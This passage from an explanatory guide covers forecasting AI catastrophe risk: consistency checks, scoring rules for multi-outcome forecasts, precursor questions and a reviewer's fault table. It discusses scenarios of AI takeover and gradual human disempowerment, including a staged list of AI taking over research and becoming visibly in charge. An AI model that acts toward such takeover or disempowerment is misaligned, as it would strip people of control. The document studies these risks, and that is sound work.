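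He had published less dramatic numbers two months earlier in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). All things considered, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He put these figures in a footnote and called them a way of stating subjective beliefs. Of these news articles, only Dellinger's mentions them.

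A handful of articles isn't enough to estimate how often such errors happen, but these examples are a reason to put the unconditional figure and its time horizon in the main sentence, with any conditional figure after it. Careful wording can make the mistake less likely but can't rule it out, since some writers dropped Christiano's condition even though he stated it clearly in the lecture.

### Consistency checks

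At every horizon, the probabilities of each type of loss coming first and the probability of no loss must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A reviewer can check this without knowing anything about AI.

A cumulative incidence should not fall as the horizon lengthens, because any future in which takeover came first by 2035 is also one in which it came first by 2045. Christiano's September figures meet this requirement, rising from 4% at one year to 15% at three years. Unlike his November figures, they share a date and have no condition attached, so they can form a curve. The implied hazard is 0.041 in the first year and averages 0.061 per year over the next two.

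Peterson's bounds provide another check, because a pathway's net probability can never be lower than its first-arrival probability. A report on the main example that put the net probability of disempowerment at 25% would fail this check, because disempowerment's first-arrival probability is higher than that.

Finally, conditional forecasts must average to the unconditional one when weighted by the probability of each condition. Suppose someone combines Christiano's unconditional 15% from September with his 50% from November, which assumed full-speed development. The probability of full-speed development could then be at most 30%, because 30% of 50% is already 15% even if slower development carries no risk. If the risk under slower development were 10% (an invented figure), the probability of full-speed development would be 12.5%.

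Christiano more likely changed his mind than contradicted himself, since his one-year estimate rose from 4% to roughly 10% over the same two months. The forecasts seem to conflict because he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. A reviewer should compare the dates of two forecasts before calling them inconsistent.

A forecast can pass every check and still be badly wrong. The main example passes all of them, and its inputs are invented.

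### Scoring a forecast with several outcomes

Forecasting contests commonly use two scores, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If takeover came first, the forecast in the main example would have a Brier score of 0.57² + 0.30² + 0.27² = 0.49.

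| What happens within 30 years | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover first | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Disempowerment first | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 1.31 |

Someone who gave each outcome one third would get a Brier score of 0.67 and a logarithmic score of 1.10 whatever happened. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they believe. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but the logarithmic score is infinite if an outcome with a probability of zero occurs. The forecast in the main example would therefore get an infinite logarithmic score if a small group of people seized power, because it assumes that outcome has zero probability.

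These scores are of little use for permanent failures, because nobody can confirm a lock-in when it happens, and after a takeover there may be nobody to publish the results. This also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. If only years without a takeover are scored, forecasters do best by always reporting zero. Suppose one forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance in the next year and another gives it 1%. If no takeover happens, their logarithmic scores are 0.105 and 0.010, and the second forecaster wins because lower is better. If a takeover does happen, the scores are 2.3 and 4.6, which favor the first forecaster, but they may never be published.

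### Testing part of the model with dated questions

Forecasters can instead score *precursor questions*, which have a deadline and concern something the model predicts while people still have control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates several events that people run together when they talk about AI timelines:

- an AI system gains a particular ability
- AI has some effect on the physical world
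- human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI takes over AI research and people are out of the loop
- AI systems are visibly in charge
- everyone is dead

People could use public records or audits to check whether AI systems have gained a new ability, caused a physical effect or automated research. But the point of no return may not be observable, and by the time AI systems are visibly in charge, it is too late for scoring the forecast to be useful.

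Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 could become a precursor question if someone defined superintelligence precisely. The question would have to be void if developers slowed down, because he assumed they would not. Given that assumption, dividing his 10% takeover risk by one third does not give a valid 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover.

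Christiano also suggests a test of how quickly the dangerous period might unfold. If automated research sets off an intelligence explosion, he thinks the first six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much slower progress in those six months would be a reason to spread the takeover hazard over more years.

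For gradual disempowerment, forecasters could ask whether employees' share of US gross domestic income will fall below 48% in any year before 2030. A question about reversal would measure lock-in more directly, for example whether a government that decides to take a public service back from AI succeeds within two years.

Forecasters should write down in advance how the forecast would change if a precursor occurred and if it didn't, so that they can't decide later that the result was irrelevant. In the main example, takeover has a 26% chance of coming first within five years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precursor has a 40% chance of occurring, and that the forecaster would move to 38% if it did and 18% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 18% = 26%, which matches the current forecast, so the planned updates are consistent.

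Precursor questions mostly test the early links in the chain. A forecaster could predict every new ability correctly and still be wrong about whether AI systems would use those abilities to seize control. Ten questions about the speed of progress also amount to much less than ten independent tests, because one surprise could settle most of them.

### Faults a reviewer can spot quickly

| What the reviewer sees | Likely mistake |
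|---|---|
| The pathways add up to more than 100% | The forecaster added net probabilities or fitted a separate Fine–Gray model to each pathway |
| No row for futures in which people keep control | Nobody has checked the total |
| A probability without a date | The forecaster may have combined sources with different horizons |
| Identical net and first-arrival probabilities over 30 years, with large risks on both pathways | The forecaster treated the two as the same thing |
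| A policy halves the takeover hazard and the probability of disempowerment stays exactly the same | The forecaster changed one figure without recalculating the other |
| The range for the total equals the sum of the separate ranges | The forecaster summarized each outcome before combining them |
| A high probability of disempowerment with no test of permanence | The forecaster counted dependence that people could still reverse |
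| "42.99%" from hazards that rest on judgment | The forecaster copied the spreadsheet's precision |
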